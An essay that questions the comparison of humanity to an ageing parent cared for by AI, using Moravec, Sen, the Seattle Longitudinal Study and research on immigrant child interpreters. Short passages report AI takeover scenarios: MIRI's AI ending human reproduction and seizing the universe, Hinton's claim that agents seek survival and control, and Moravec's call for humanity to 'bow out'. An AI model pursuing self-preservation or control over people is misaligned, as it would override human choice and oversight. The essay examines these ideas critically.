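# Is a humanity outstripped by AI like an ageing parent? Falling behind, declining, and the norms of elder care

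## The comparison with an elderly parent and three reasons to doubt it

Writers on artificial intelligence often use family comparisons to describe a future in which machines surpass the people who built them. In one, humanity is an ageing parent, and the AIs are grown children who have overtaken it and now look after it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this comparison in a few lines near the end of *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), an essay mostly about computing power.

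Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at almost 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), about a million times that of a 1999 personal computer, and expected computers to close the gap in two or three more decades. He expected robots to reach the levels of a lizard, a mouse and then a monkey along the way, and to do paid work at each stage. Once robots worked better and more cheaply than people, he thought, they would push people out of "essential roles" and might rather quickly "displace us from existence".

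This did not alarm him much, because he regarded the machines as "mind children", "ourselves in more potent form". He therefore thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". People could probably arrange a "comfortable retirement" before fading away, he thought. Just as some grown children can be persuaded to look after elderly parents, "tame" superintelligences could be built and induced to protect and support humanity, "for a while". The long-term future would belong to unconstrained, "wild" intelligences.

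The passage is more hedged than people tend to remember. In it, only some children care for their parents, they need convincing, and the arrangement takes advance planning and "diligent maintenance". But in *you robot* (2005), a magazine profile from a few years later, Moravec is sure that the mind children will take good care of us in our "evolutionary dotage".

But dotage means decline, and nothing in Moravec's argument has people getting worse at anything. His premise is that robots do the work better and more cheaply. Someone who "can no longer contribute" could be a bookkeeper who can't add up a column any more, or one who adds as well as she ever did but is outperformed by a spreadsheet. Moravec's premise describes the second. Perhaps she should give up the job, but it takes a further step to say that she should bow out of existence. The family comparison makes that step easy to miss,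 because a parent who makes way for her children was going to die anyway.

His "retirement" has little to do with age either. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, held in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec said that fully automated industry would create so much wealth that "retirement can begin at birth". The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of his book *Robot*, predicts a long, idyllic retirement as early as 2050, with unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure, but also says that people may end up with the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. People could retire at birth, or live like healthy animals in a preserve, without having declined.

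### Getting worse, falling behind, falling short

Three terms distinguish these cases. *Absolute diminishment* is a person's or group's loss of ability they once had. *Relative diminishment* is falling behind others because they have become more able, without losing any ability oneself. A *shortfall* is having less ability than one's surroundings demand, whether because ability fell or because demands rose.

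Let H be human ability, A the ability of AI, and D the level of ability the environment demands, all measured on one scale. Absolute diminishment means H has fallen. Relative diminishment means H has held steady while A has risen, so the ratio of H to A has fallen. A shortfall means H is less than D, and its size is D − H.

Suppose that H stays at 100 throughout while A climbs from 50 to 1,000.

| | H | A | D | H ÷ A | H − D |
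|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 60 | 2 | 40 |
| AI improves, demands stay put | 100 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.1 | 40 |
| AI improves, demands rise | 100 | 1,000 | 120 | 0.1 | −20 |

Human ability stays at 100 while the machines' ability, A, rises from 50 to 1,000, so people go from twice as able as the machines to a tenth as able. If D, the ability people need, stays at 60, they still exceed it by 40, even after A passes 100. If D rises to 120, they fall 20 short, although they can still do everything they could do at the start.

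An old man can have the same shortfall of 20 if D stays at 60 and his ability drops from 100 to 40. Both parties then need the same amount of help, but the remedies differ. A surgeon can sometimes restore the old man's ability by removing a cataract. Where D has risen and H has not changed, there is no lost ability to restore, and the choice is between helping people and making the world easier to manage again.

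In this scheme, A can cause a shortfall only through D. The economist Amartya Sen found the same structure in a dispute over whether poverty in rich countries is absolute or relative. His 1982 lecture, *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), distinguished achieving less than others from achieving less in absolute terms *because* one has fallen behind them. He said it would be absurd to call a man poor because he can buy only one Cadillac a day where his neighbours buy two. But where most families drive, public transport may be poor, and a family without a car may then be stuck in a way it would not have been in a poorer country. In Sen's other examples, a child without a television falls behind at school if lessons assume one, and Adam Smith's day-labourer is ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. People's needs to get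 about, to learn and to appear in public without shame stay the same, but meeting them takes more money when the neighbours are richer.

The man with one Cadillac is in the middle row of the table, and the carless family is in the bottom row. Sen was writing about goods, but disability researchers made much the same point about abilities. *The disablement process* (1994), a paper on how illness turns into difficulty with daily life, treats disability as "a gap between personal capability and environmental demand", not a characteristic of the person. It adds that survey researchers and clinicians tend to measure capability and overlook how much people do to reduce demand.

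Gerontologists have a related idea in Lawton and Nahemow's competence–press model, which compares an old person's capabilities with the demands of her surroundings. *Does welfare technology contribute to security, activity, participation and independence within municipal elder care?* explains that, in this model, a person with low capacity is more sensitive to changes in those demands. This is a reason to distrust the single H in the table. Someone with a capacity of 70 has only 10 to spare when D is 60 and falls short once D passes 70, while someone at 130 can still cope when D is 120. Humanity would therefore not fall short all at once, and some people could do so decades before others. The demands would also rise unevenly, since machines might make it harder to earn a living as a translator but much easier to find one's way around a foreign city.

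Moravec himself once described how people could fall short without declining. In an earlier essay, *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that human minds evolved for a stone-age life and not for the complexity of the last ten thousand years. People kept up, "after a fashion", through the division of labour, schooling and written records, and now through machines that are becoming indispensable. If that is right, D has long been above unaided H, yet nobody takes the invention of writing as a sign that humanity was in decline.

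### Where the comparison may fail

An obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that human abilities need not shrink. An elderly parent needs care, on this comparison, because she can no longer do what she once did, but people living alongside an AI at 1,000 may see, walk and reason as well as their grandparents did. Some might do better. According to The Futurist, Moravec expected technology to offer superior artificial replacements for every human part, down to the neurons of the brain.

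Falling behind also gives no reason to think humanity is near death. An old person's frailty and approaching death have common causes in the body, so a carer can often infer one from the other. Being outpaced does not by itself bring a species closer to extinction. In *you robot*, Moravec expects humanity to end because about 99 percent of all species go extinct, and he asks why humans should be different. But this figure doesn't indicate when a species will die out. It applied just as well to the first humans as to those alive now, and it has nothing to do with AI. The essay of 2000 describes a different danger, that robots displace people. In that case the supposed carers would be causing the death, so they could hardly use humanity's short remaining time to justify how they treat it.

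People may also choose to depend on AI. *Chosen dependence* is reliance on others that a person takes up freely and could give up again. A woman with dementia did not choose to need her daughter, but a society that hands its bookkeeping to machines may have chosen to, and may be able to take the work back. Moravec's retirement sounds like chosen dependence, since people are to arrange it for themselves.

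Whether they could give it up again depends on H and D, though. With H at 100 and D at 60, people can switch the machines off and manage, but with D at 120 they can't unless they first simplify the world they live in. A dependence that began as a choice can therefore stop being one without anybody losing any ability. *The disablement process* distinguishes the difficulty a person has with assistance from the difficulty she would have without it. Similarly, a society can look competent with its machines running, but its freedom to give them up depends on how well it would manage without them.

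Dependence can also arise in a worse way, when help weakens or discourages the ability it replaces. This is *induced dependence*. If it happens on a large scale, H falls, and people's abilities decline in absolute terms, as the comparison assumed. So the doubts are not independent of one another, because a careless choice to depend on AI might make it false that human abilities never shrank.

### When a norm carries over

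This matters because people want advice from the comparison. *Elder-care norms* are the rules for how adult children and carers should treat an old person. If humanity resembles an elderly parent, developers might be able to use these norms to decide how an AI should treat humanity. But each norm has a *ground*, the fact that justifies it, such as need, gratitude or the nearness of death. For instance, the ground for presuming that an old woman may decide for herself is her competence. A norm carries over from parents to humanity only if its ground does too, or if another ground replaces it.

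A version of this appears in California's Civil Code, in a list of maxims, most of them from 1872, which Adams Stirling's *Maxims of Jurisprudence* reproduces. One is "When the reason of a rule ceases, so should the rule itself", and the one next to it is that the same reason should bring the same rule. By these maxims, we can't adopt a norm of elder care merely because the AIs are in some sense our children, or reject one merely because humanity isn't old.

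A son might hide his father's car keys because the father's eyesight has dropped below what the road requires. The father's age matters only as the cause of that shortfall. The son's reason does not carry over to human drivers who are simply worse than a machine, because they still see well enough for the roads as they are. If machine traffic became too fast for any human to follow, there would again be a case for hiding the keys, or for slowing the traffic down. A daughter might visit her mother every Sunday because her mother may not have many Sundays left, and that reason does not apply to humanity. She may also visit because she enjoys her mother's company, which is a reason that doesn't depend on anyone dying.

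The argument from gratitude is harder to apply to AI. Grown children owe their parents something partly because their parents brought them up, often making great sacrifices to do so. It is far from clear whether building and training an AI in order to sell its services creates a similar debt, and calling the AI a "mind child" does not settle the question.

### Whether an AI would care

Even if filial feeling would not move any AI to treat humanity as it should, the question of how AI ought to act would remain open. Developers who knew which norms were right could try to build them in without relying on affection.

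The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks AI is unlikely to develop filial feeling toward humans. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, a page by the institute, notes that children care for their parents in only a few species. It attributes this care in humans to an evolutionary history that AI does not share, including long childhoods, grown offspring who help to raise their siblings, and grandparents who are worth keeping alive for the knowledge they can pass on. The institute also thinks training on human writing would not reliably produce the feeling. It expects that an AI that did learn something similar would probably care about some strange correlate of what human children care about, and might keep people alive against their will.

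The institute's list of outcomes also includes an AI that stops people from reproducing and gives the final generation a modestly comfortable environment, while it takes the rest of the universe for itself. That is uncomfortably close to what Moravec offered as a good ending. His last people retire willingly, whereas the institute's AI doesn't ask them, but the two scenes might look much the same from the outside. A warm feeling towards its makers would therefore not be enough, because it matters what the feeling leads the AI to do.

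Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that current AI systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal someone gives them, not with our well-being (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He places his hope in a different family relationship, in which the AI is a mother and humanity is her infant.

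Hinton presented the idea at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, which Rogelberg (2025) covered in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*. He argued that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, so people should not plan on dominating it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. TMTPost's *Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans* reports his explanation that the mother can't bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for being kind, and she genuinely cares. Developers would have to give AI this instinct, as evolution gave it to human mothers. Hinton expects that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct even if they could, because they would not want their children to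 die.

Hinton presents this modestly. At a later talk in Toronto, he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. When asked in November 2025 whether anyone had started work on it, he answered "Not really". Csaba Balogh quotes that reply in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a first attempt at a formal version. Balogh simulates a world with a few people who get thirsty and a neural network that can bring them water or get on with its own task. He proves that if neither the network's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the people, changing which outcomes are labelled as harm does not affect what it learns, so care has to come from outside. He therefore adds a fixed vocabulary of harm, a learned measure of which actions are acceptable, and a veto on the rest.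 With these in place, his networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

That is a small world, and the guarantee holds only while the veto and the rule for updating the network stay protected. Balogh has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep the mechanism, and that choice is the most important part of Hinton's proposal. In Balogh's version, the network also begins as the child, and somebody has to bring it up.

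The infant differs from the elderly parent in ways that change which norms could apply. A baby has a shortfall with no diminishment of either kind, since its H starts far below D and rises. It has never run its own life, so there are no earlier decisions to respect, and its mother owes it no gratitude. An old woman has decades of decisions behind her and can say what she wants, and humanity is much more like her in this respect. The baby also has "control" only in a weak sense. Its crying gets the mother out of bed, but she decides what the crying means and what to do about it.

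In terms of time, humanity may look more like an infant than an elderly parent. For this reason, the LessWrong essay *What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?* prefers to cast AI as the parent. A good parent gives a child room to make mistakes and withdraws support as the child becomes more competent. Casting humanity as the parent brings in what the essay calls "tacit successionism", the unspoken assumption that what comes next must displace what came before. This is a fair criticism of Moravec's "bow out".

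But children usually catch up with their mothers. BetaKit reports that one of Hinton's slides in Toronto described the AI as wanting people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". If H stops at 100 and A is at 1,000, humanity will never be the AI's equal, so an AI mother that plans to let go only when it is will never do so.

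## Older people in the Seattle Longitudinal Study: how much is decline and how much is being overtaken

Anyone who objects to the comparison because human abilities need not shrink is assuming that an elderly parent's abilities have shrunk. Some plainly have, but psychologists have found it hard to establish how much old people lose. An old woman who scores below a young one on a test may have declined, or she may never have scored any higher.

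Researchers measure mental ageing in two main ways. A *cross-sectional* study tests people of different ages at about the same time. It is quick, but the seventy-year-olds in it also had different schooling and jobs from the twenty-five-year-olds, which could affect their scores as much as age does. A gap between the age groups can therefore reflect any mixture of older people declining and being overtaken. A *longitudinal* study tests the same people repeatedly over the years and compares each person's scores with her own earlier ones, so it is the only one of the two that directly measures absolute decline.

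### The Seattle study

K. Warner Schaie, an American psychologist, ran into this problem in his doctoral research. The Seattle Longitudinal Study's *History* describes how, in 1956, he tested 500 members of a Seattle health plan, with 25 men and 25 women in each five-year age band from 21 to 70. The plan's medical director invited a random selection of members as part of a satisfaction survey, which Schaie ran in return for access. Inviting people through the survey reduced the risk of attracting only those interested in mental tests.

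Older people did worse on many of the tests, as in earlier cross-sectional studies. But Schaie had also read about studies that had followed the same people into middle age, in which most abilities did not decline. So in 1963 he retested about 300 of his original participants and tested almost 1,000 new ones. The new cross-section showed a pattern similar to the old one, but the retested people peaked later and declined more slowly. He held back the results until he could explain the discrepancy.

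His team repeated the exercise every seven years, each time retesting whoever they could and adding a new random sample. *The Seattle Longitudinal Study*, by Schaie, Willis and Caskie, reports that the study had 4,857 participants by 1998. More than half of them took the tests only once, and 36 took them seven times over 42 years. Only 11 to 16 percent of the people invited agreed to take part, although those who did were demographically similar to the plan's membership.

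The study covers six abilities. Verbal comprehension is largely vocabulary, spatial orientation means turning shapes around in one's head, and inductive reasoning includes finding the rule behind a series. The other three are doing arithmetic quickly, spotting and comparing figures at speed, and recalling lists of words. *What Can We Learn From Longitudinal Studies of Adult Development?* (Schaie, 2005) compares the results of the two methods. The last column below gives the difference between the earliest-born and latest-born participants at the same ages, in standard deviations (SD). The SD is a measure of spread, and about two-thirds of people usually score within one SD of the average.

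| Ability | Older people score lower from age (cross-sectional) | Retested people decline by age (longitudinal) | Change over 70 years of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual speed | 46 | 60 | up about 1 SD |
| Inductive reasoning | 46 | 67 | up about 1 SD |
| Spatial orientation | 46 | 67 | up 0.6 SD |
| Verbal memory | 39 | 67 | up 0.7 SD |
| Numeric ability | no steady fall | 60 | slightly down |
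| Verbal comprehension | no steady fall | 81 | uneven, with recent falls |

For the four abilities in the upper rows, decline seems to start 14 to 28 years earlier in the cross-sectional data than in the longitudinal data. These are also the abilities on which later generations did much better. The youngest and oldest groups in the cross-sectional data differed on them by about 2 SD. Schaie and colleagues put the average loss among people they followed at under 0.2 SD before age 60 and about 1 SD by 81. Even at 81, fewer than half had reliably declined on any particular ability over the previous seven years.

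Numeric ability showed the opposite pattern. The age groups differed little at any one time, but people who were retested had declined considerably. Later generations were no better at arithmetic, and the most recent were worse, so older people's decline did not show up as a gap between age groups.

### Rising scores and a worked example

Psychologists call the rise in test scores between generations the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries. The gains ranged from 5 to 25 IQ points in a single generation, on a scale where 15 points is one standard deviation. *Birth cohort differences in cognitive performance in 75- and 80-year-olds* reports that young Americans gained about 22 points between 1932 and 2002. A child who was average in 1932 would score about 78 by the standards of 2002, which looks like a serious weakness even though the child's answers are the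 same.

In the Seattle study, people born around 1952 scored about half an SD higher on reasoning than those born around 1931. Schaie, Willis and Pennak (2005), in *An Historical Framework for Cohort Differences in Intelligence*, found even larger gains among people born early in the century.

To see what this does to an old person's score, take a woman born in 1931, who was 25 in the study's first round and 67 in its seventh. Salthouse (2015), in *Implications of the Flynn effect for age–cognition relations*, reanalysed the study's reasoning scores on a scale where one SD is 10 points. In any given year, scores were 0.38 points lower for each additional year of age. At any given age, they rose by 0.20 points with each calendar year. Over 42 years these trends come to about 16.0 and 8.4 points. If we set the average 25-year-old in 1956 at 50, we get these averages:

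| | Aged 25 | Aged 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 50.0 | 34.0 |
| 1998 | 58.4 | 42.4 |

In 1998 our woman, if she is average, scores 42.4, which is 16 points below the 25-year-olds. People of her generation scored 50 at 25, so she has lost 7.6 points. The other 8.4, a little over half of the gap, come from being overtaken, because young people's scores have risen by that much since 1956. In a cross-sectional study, all 16 points would look like decline.

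That calculation compares different people from the same generation. The people who came back every seven years did better still. Their average changes from age 25 to 67 add up to a loss of only 0.2 points, which would give our woman a score of 49.8. Neither figure is quite reliable. The health plan grew from about 18,000 potential participants to more than 400,000 members, so those who joined the study in the 1990s may differ from those who joined in 1956. The returning participants had practice with the tests, and their results leave out everyone who dropped out. I suspect the true loss lies between the two figures.

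Salthouse himself draws a different conclusion from these data, that the Flynn effect distorts longitudinal studies more than cross-sectional ones. Scores rose at about the same rate at every age, which suggests that whatever raised them affected everyone alive at the time, not only the young. In that case the returning participants benefited too, which hid some of the effect of ageing. When he subtracts this benefit, their loss between ages 25 and 67 grows from 0.2 points to about 8.

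This is a good objection if the question is what ageing does to the mind, but it matters less if the question is whether a parent has got worse. If modern life improved her reasoning by as much as age took away, she can still reason as well as she could at 25. The exception would be if people had merely become more used to taking tests, because then their scores would have risen without any gain in ability.

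Schaie also compared real parents with their grown children. Both were tested at similar ages, so the parents were not at a disadvantage for being older. The children did better on vocabulary, spatial and reasoning tests, and the parents did better on arithmetic and word fluency. Between their mid-60s and early 70s, the parents declined on five of six abilities and the children on only two.

### The decline that repeated testing can hide

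Practice makes people in longitudinal studies appear to decline less than they do. In *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) studied 1,608 American men who had served in the military during the Vietnam era and who took 30 measures of mental ability up to four times over 20 years. In the second and third rounds, the researchers also recruited men of the same age who had never taken the tests, which let them estimate how much earlier testing had helped the others. It helped on 12 of the 30 measures in the second round and still helped on 7 in the fourth, by up to about a third of a standard deviation. When the researchers removed this advantage, the share of men with mild cognitive impairment in the fourth round, at an average age of 74, rose from 16.3 to 21 percent. Memory tests, which doctors rely on to detect early dementia,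 were among the most affected.

Dropout has a similar effect. In the Seattle data that Salthouse used, 43 percent of participants did not return after seven years, and those who did return had outperformed those who didn't. If people whose minds are failing are more likely to stay away, the average change among those who return will understate the decline. *The Seattle Longitudinal Study* reports that perceptual speed declines almost in a straight line from young adulthood, so the age of 60 in the table is when the loss becomes reliably detectable over a seven-year interval, not when it begins.

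More recent work finds decline earlier still. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (Novotný, Klil-Drori and colleagues, 2026) followed 14,389 adults in China, the United States and the Czech Republic for about eight years. People aged 31 to 40 lost an average of 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the losses grew much faster after 60. Attention, language and other abilities apart from memory began to decline in the early thirties, while memory declined only after 50. A loss of 1.2 points would not affect daily life, and when the countries were taken separately, overall decline appeared later in two of the three. Many individuals stayed level and some improved. But the study compared people with their own earlier scores, so the Flynn effect cannot have made the old look worse.

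Dementia is an absolute decline on any measure. A man who can't find his way home along a street he has walked for forty years has lost an ability he once had, regardless of how well others do. Schaie's team found that, for many people, they could have predicted the diagnosis at least 14 years ahead from earlier test results. So some apparently healthy people in studies of normal ageing are already in the early stages of a disease.

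Many people also decline steeply in the last years of life, which researchers call *terminal decline*. It is less clear whether later generations are better protected from it. *Cohorts based on decade of death* (Hülür, Infurna and colleagues) found no trend in favour of later generations in an American study of memory. *Delayed onset of cognitive terminal decline in later born cohorts* (Thorvaldsson, Skoog and Johansson, 2025) found that the drop began later in people born 29 years after an earlier group.

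Some losses are reversible, however. Schaie attributes the gap between young and old partly to brain disease, partly to skills that people have stopped using, and partly to skills that have gone out of date. His team trained people aged 64 and over in either reasoning or spatial problems, in five one-hour sessions. Their scores rose by about half a standard deviation, and 40 percent of those who had declined returned to their level of 14 years earlier. Because the training taught strategies for that kind of problem, it may have improved test scores more than everyday thinking. But the results suggest that some people had declined mainly because they had stopped using the ability.

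### When old skills lose their value

Schaie says that growing numbers of older people "have not declined but appear obsolete" beside the young. Technology changes the skills jobs require, and employers prefer to train younger workers in the new ones. In sociology, a similar idea underlies the broader *modernization theory* of ageing, which Donald Cowgill and Lowell Holmes proposed in 1972. According to this theory, old people lose status as societies industrialise.

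In *Aging in Comparative Cultural Perspective*, Cowgill (1981) traces this loss to four changes. Better health care produces more old people, who compete with the young for jobs until society makes them retire. New technology creates new occupations, which the young enter first. Migration to cities separates grown children from their parents. Schools and books replace old people as keepers of knowledge. He writes that elders among the Bantu-speaking peoples of southern and eastern Africa had served as judges, teachers and historians in communities without libraries.

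An elder whose grandchildren learn to read may remember as much as she ever did and still meet the demands of her own life, but other people no longer need what she knows. Moravec's people who "can no longer contribute" are in much the same position, so if Cowgill were right, her situation would be the closest thing in human history to the future Moravec described.

But the evidence for the theory is mixed. By 1981 Cowgill himself thought the original version "over-simplified" and expected the status of old people to rise again in post-industrial societies. Drawing on anthropological work from the 1940s, Martin and Kinsella note in *Research on the Demography of Aging in Developing Countries* that old people did not always have high status before modernization. A 1974 comparison of 31 countries found that the position of older people fell in the early stages of modernization and then recovered.

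Rudnev and Vauclair (2022), in *Revisiting Cowgill's modernisation theory*, tested the theory on about 78,000 people in 58 countries. The survey asked respondents how most people in their country viewed the social position of people over 70 and of people in their forties, and the researchers compared the answers. Old people had lower standing in more modernized countries, with a correlation of −0.57, but the share of old people in the population accounted for most of this. Once the researchers controlled for that share, neither national income nor the level of schooling made a significant difference, though both should matter if old people lose status because their skills and knowledge go out of date.

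Rudnev and Vauclair suggest that societies value old people less when there are too few roles for them, which can happen without anyone outperforming them. The researchers think obsolete skills may also have played a part in post-communist countries, where old people's standing was especially low and the change of system had suddenly devalued many of their skills. Like any cross-sectional study, theirs compares countries at one time, so it cannot show that old people in any country lost status as it modernized.

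### How different is the parent from humanity?

A declining parent differs clearly from an overtaken humanity when she is 85 and frail or has dementia, but much less clearly when she is 67 and healthy. On the Seattle figures, at least half of the gap between her reasoning and that of the young may exist because they reason better than her generation did at their age, and her vocabulary may have declined little or not at all. Few people would say that this entitles her children to take over her decisions. Families already have a good deal of experience with parents being overtaken, and the norms that suit a healthy 67-year-old may be a better guide for humanity than those for someone who needs nursing.

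But the gap between generations is small compared with the one in Moravec's scenario. An advantage of 8.4 points is less than one standard deviation, so many 67-year-olds still reason better than many 25-year-olds. If AI were ten times as able as people at everything, there would be no such overlap, and a norm that works between a mother and her slightly quicker son might not work between people and AI.

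The arithmetic scores also show that a group can get worse without any of its members declining. In Seattle, people born around 1924 were better with numbers than those born before or after them. The later generations never had as much of this skill, so the population's ability fell as they replaced their elders. Humanity could decline in absolute terms in the same way if each generation learned less of what machines already do well.

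## Immigrant parents whose children interpret for them: dependence without decline

A healthy 67-year-old whose children reason a little faster than she does can usually still run her own life. But some parents need their children's help without having declined. A 40-year-old woman who moves from Lebanon to Sydney can budget, argue and do her old job as well as she could the week before, but she may not be able to read a letter from her son's school. Her ability, H, has stayed the same while the demands on her, D, have risen, so she has a shortfall without absolute diminishment. Her son, who learns English in class, soon copes with the new demands better than she does.

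Psychologists call what he does for her *language brokering*, which means translating and interpreting for relatives without being trained to do it. *Friendly Takeover* (Titzmann and Michel, 2017) describes a survey of 185 mothers and their adolescent children who had moved to Germany from the former Soviet Union. These families faced fewer obstacles than most immigrants because they were ethnic Germans who could get citizenship on arrival. The adolescents had lived in Germany for almost ten years on average, yet about 90 percent had translated or interpreted in the previous three months.

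### What the children do, and the power it gives them

Those adolescents translated school letters, medical forms, bills, job applications, insurance forms and bank statements. Children also interpret aloud in shops, banks and doctors' surgeries, and at parent–teacher meetings, where a girl may have to translate her teacher's opinion of her own work. Even with a perfect translation of an insurance form, a mother may not know what to do with it. Many young people also explain how institutions work, and some explain what other people's expressions mean, according to *Cultural Brokering in Immigrant Families* (Subramoney, Walle and colleagues, 2025).

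For *Hidden care* (2024), Narchal and Hembrow interviewed 14 adults in Sydney who had started interpreting for their parents between the ages of 7 and 16. The parents of one of them, Ray, could not follow how people buy homes in Australia, so he decided what to offer and put in the bid himself. Another, Alexa, said she made decisions about "everything" and her parents just went along with them.

All 14 had softened bad news. Helen had to tell her mother that she had cancer. She called it the best cancer you could get and left out that it had spread, partly because she didn't know the Arabic words. Dina's father was reluctant to have a treatment, so she and her brothers agreed to tell him only what they wanted him to know, and she played down the risks. Alexa's parents used to watch her face to judge how serious things were, and she kept it calm so they couldn't tell.

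Other distortions are accidental. In *Maghrebi minors as translators in health services in Tarragona (Spain)*, adults describe children who skip a doctor's questions out of embarrassment. One woman recalled that as a child she did not know the word for liver, so she called it the red thing that lambs have.

Children also gain power by knowing the law. According to *Youth as contested sites of culture*, an Australian study, migrant children quickly learn about child-protection law, and some resist strict discipline by warning their parents that the state could split up the family. That may be good for a child whose parents hit her, but their authority now depends partly on laws that she understands better than they do.

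### More conflict, but no less closeness

Some researchers argue that interpreting *parentifies* children, giving them adult responsibilities and undermining their parents' authority. Others see it as ordinary help, like washing up, that brings a family closer.

*Language Brokering and Immigrant-Origin Youth's Well-Being* (Shen, Seo and colleagues, 2022) pooled 65 studies of 17,791 young people, whose average age was about 17. The table gives the average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1. Those in brackets were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

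| | Conflict with parents | Closeness to parents | Young person's distress | Young person's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting often | 0.22 | (0.01) | 0.14 | (−0.01) |
| Good feelings about interpreting | (−0.02) | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| Bad feelings about interpreting | 0.20 | (−0.11) | 0.22 | (−0.17) |

Young people who often interpret for their parents report somewhat more conflict with them, but are about as close to them as those who rarely interpret, so both theories could be partly right. The correlations are small. The correlation with conflict is 0.22, so differences in how often young people interpret account for about 5 percent of the variation in conflict (0.22 squared is about 0.05). School results showed no clear relationship with interpreting.

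The evidence for role reversal is similarly modest. Titzmann and Michel compared the immigrant adolescents with 197 native German ones. The immigrants took on more of their parents' practical responsibilities, such as financial decisions, and gave them more emotional support, by about 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations respectively. Among the immigrants, those who interpreted more did more of both. Oznobishin and Kurman, in *Parent-Child Role Reversal and Psychological Adjustment Among Immigrant Youth in Israel*, found that young immigrants from the former Soviet Union were more dominant in their families and got less support from their parents than their Israeli-born peers did. But comparing immigrants with locals cannot separate the effect of interpreting from the other effects of migration.

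Most of this research measures harm to the children, but in the comparison with AI, humanity is in the parents' position. *Do Mothers' Experiences Count?* (Song, Hou and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies to ask both sides. It surveyed 604 adolescents of Mexican origin and 595 of their mothers. Mothers who had worse experiences of a child interpreting for them felt more alienated from the child, and this alienation was associated with more symptoms such as depression and anxiety in the mothers. Their children also felt more alienated.

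The German survey suggests that mothers who rely on their children to interpret may also have a less accurate idea of how much their children confide in them. Mothers and adolescents each reported how much the adolescents told their mothers about their lives. Mothers generally thought they heard more than their children reported telling them, and the two accounts agreed less in families where the child interpreted more.

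Interpreting can seriously harm a child. Yolal Karimov (2025), in *Interpreter Child Syndrome Leading to Parentification and Anxiety in a Refugee Girl*, describes a nine-year-old Syrian who interpreted for her mother for 10 to 15 hours a week, including at gynaecological and mental health appointments. The girl developed anxiety and physical symptoms, and her schoolwork suffered. A single case cannot show how common such harm is.

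### Families in which it goes well

How much a child interprets seems to matter less than how the child experiences it. For *Language brokering profiles of Mexican-origin adolescents in immigrant communities*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 604 young interpreters in central Texas at an average age of about 13, and 334 of them were still taking part at almost 18. The researchers tested their vocabulary and their ability to spot mistranslated sentences from school letters, student-aid applications and citizenship forms, and asked how often they interpreted and how they felt about it.

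Among those who interpreted for their mothers, about 31 percent were "efficacious", meaning they did well on the tests, interpreted often and mostly felt good about it. About 11 percent were "burdened". They had average test results but thought their own language skills were poor, and they had more bad experiences than any other group, even though they interpreted relatively rarely. The efficacious group had the fewest psychological and behavioural problems and the burdened group the most. Attachment to Mexican culture in early adolescence, but not to American culture, predicted which group a young person would later belong to.

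Age matters too, at least in Germany, where interpreting was associated with more distress at about 13 and a half but not at 18. Having other people to ask also helps. Adolescents in the German survey interpreted less if they had two parents at home or if their mother had German acquaintances. Shen and colleagues found that frequent interpreting was associated with worse family relationships in samples of mostly white immigrants, such as Russians and Poles, but not in mostly Latino samples. They suggest that larger immigrant communities provide more help outside the family, though they did not test this.

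None of this shows that interpreting causes harm, or that good feelings about it protect anyone. Of the 65 studies in the meta-analysis, 59 measured everything at the same time. The other six gave similar results, as one would expect if interpreting caused conflict, but they were still correlational. Subramoney and colleagues point out that a bad relationship may also make interpreting unpleasant. A depressed teenager might give gloomy answers about both interpreting and her mother. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for symptoms in early adolescence, but they lost 45 percent of their participants by the last round.

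Families that rely heavily on a child may also be under more strain for other reasons. In the German survey, the mothers in these families tended to speak poor German, have no partner at home and know few Germans. Any of these could make a family unhappy even if the child never translated. The studies show that parents can depend on a more able child and remain close to her, but they give much weaker evidence about how much harm the dependence does when things go badly.

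### What the parents are owed: need

People usually appeal to need, gratitude or respect to explain what grown children owe their parents, and Narchal and Hembrow's interviewees mention all three. Nadine, for instance, said that she once needed her parents and that later they needed her.

Need does not depend on decline, although it seems the ground most likely to, since old people often need help because they have become frail. It requires only a shortfall in what a person can do. The woman from Lebanon needs someone to read the school letter just as much as a woman who could read it before her sight failed.

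What a person needs help with also limits what the helper may do. Dina's father lacked English, but nothing suggests he couldn't weigh the risks of a treatment against the chance of living longer. With an accurate translation, he could have accepted or refused it like any English-speaking patient. Dina's wish for him to live is easy to sympathise with, but she used a gap in his English to settle a question he could have settled himself. If he had had dementia, he might have needed help with the decision as well as the translation.

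Ray's parents are a harder case, because they didn't understand the housing market either, and explaining a market takes longer than translating a form. But they could still have told him what kind of home they wanted and how much debt they could live with. If they then asked him to handle the bidding, he would be acting for them, as an estate agent might, which is different from taking over because explaining is a nuisance.

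Parents' need for an interpreter does not by itself show that their *children* should do the job. A hospital can hire a trained interpreter instead. Shen and colleagues recommend more professional interpreters and translated documents. They also warn that governments may leave families more helpless if they ban child interpreters without providing a substitute.

### Gratitude

Gratitude explains why the duty falls on the children. Andrew called interpreting a way to give back to his parents "for giving me this life", and Alexa said her parents had gone without things so that she could have them.

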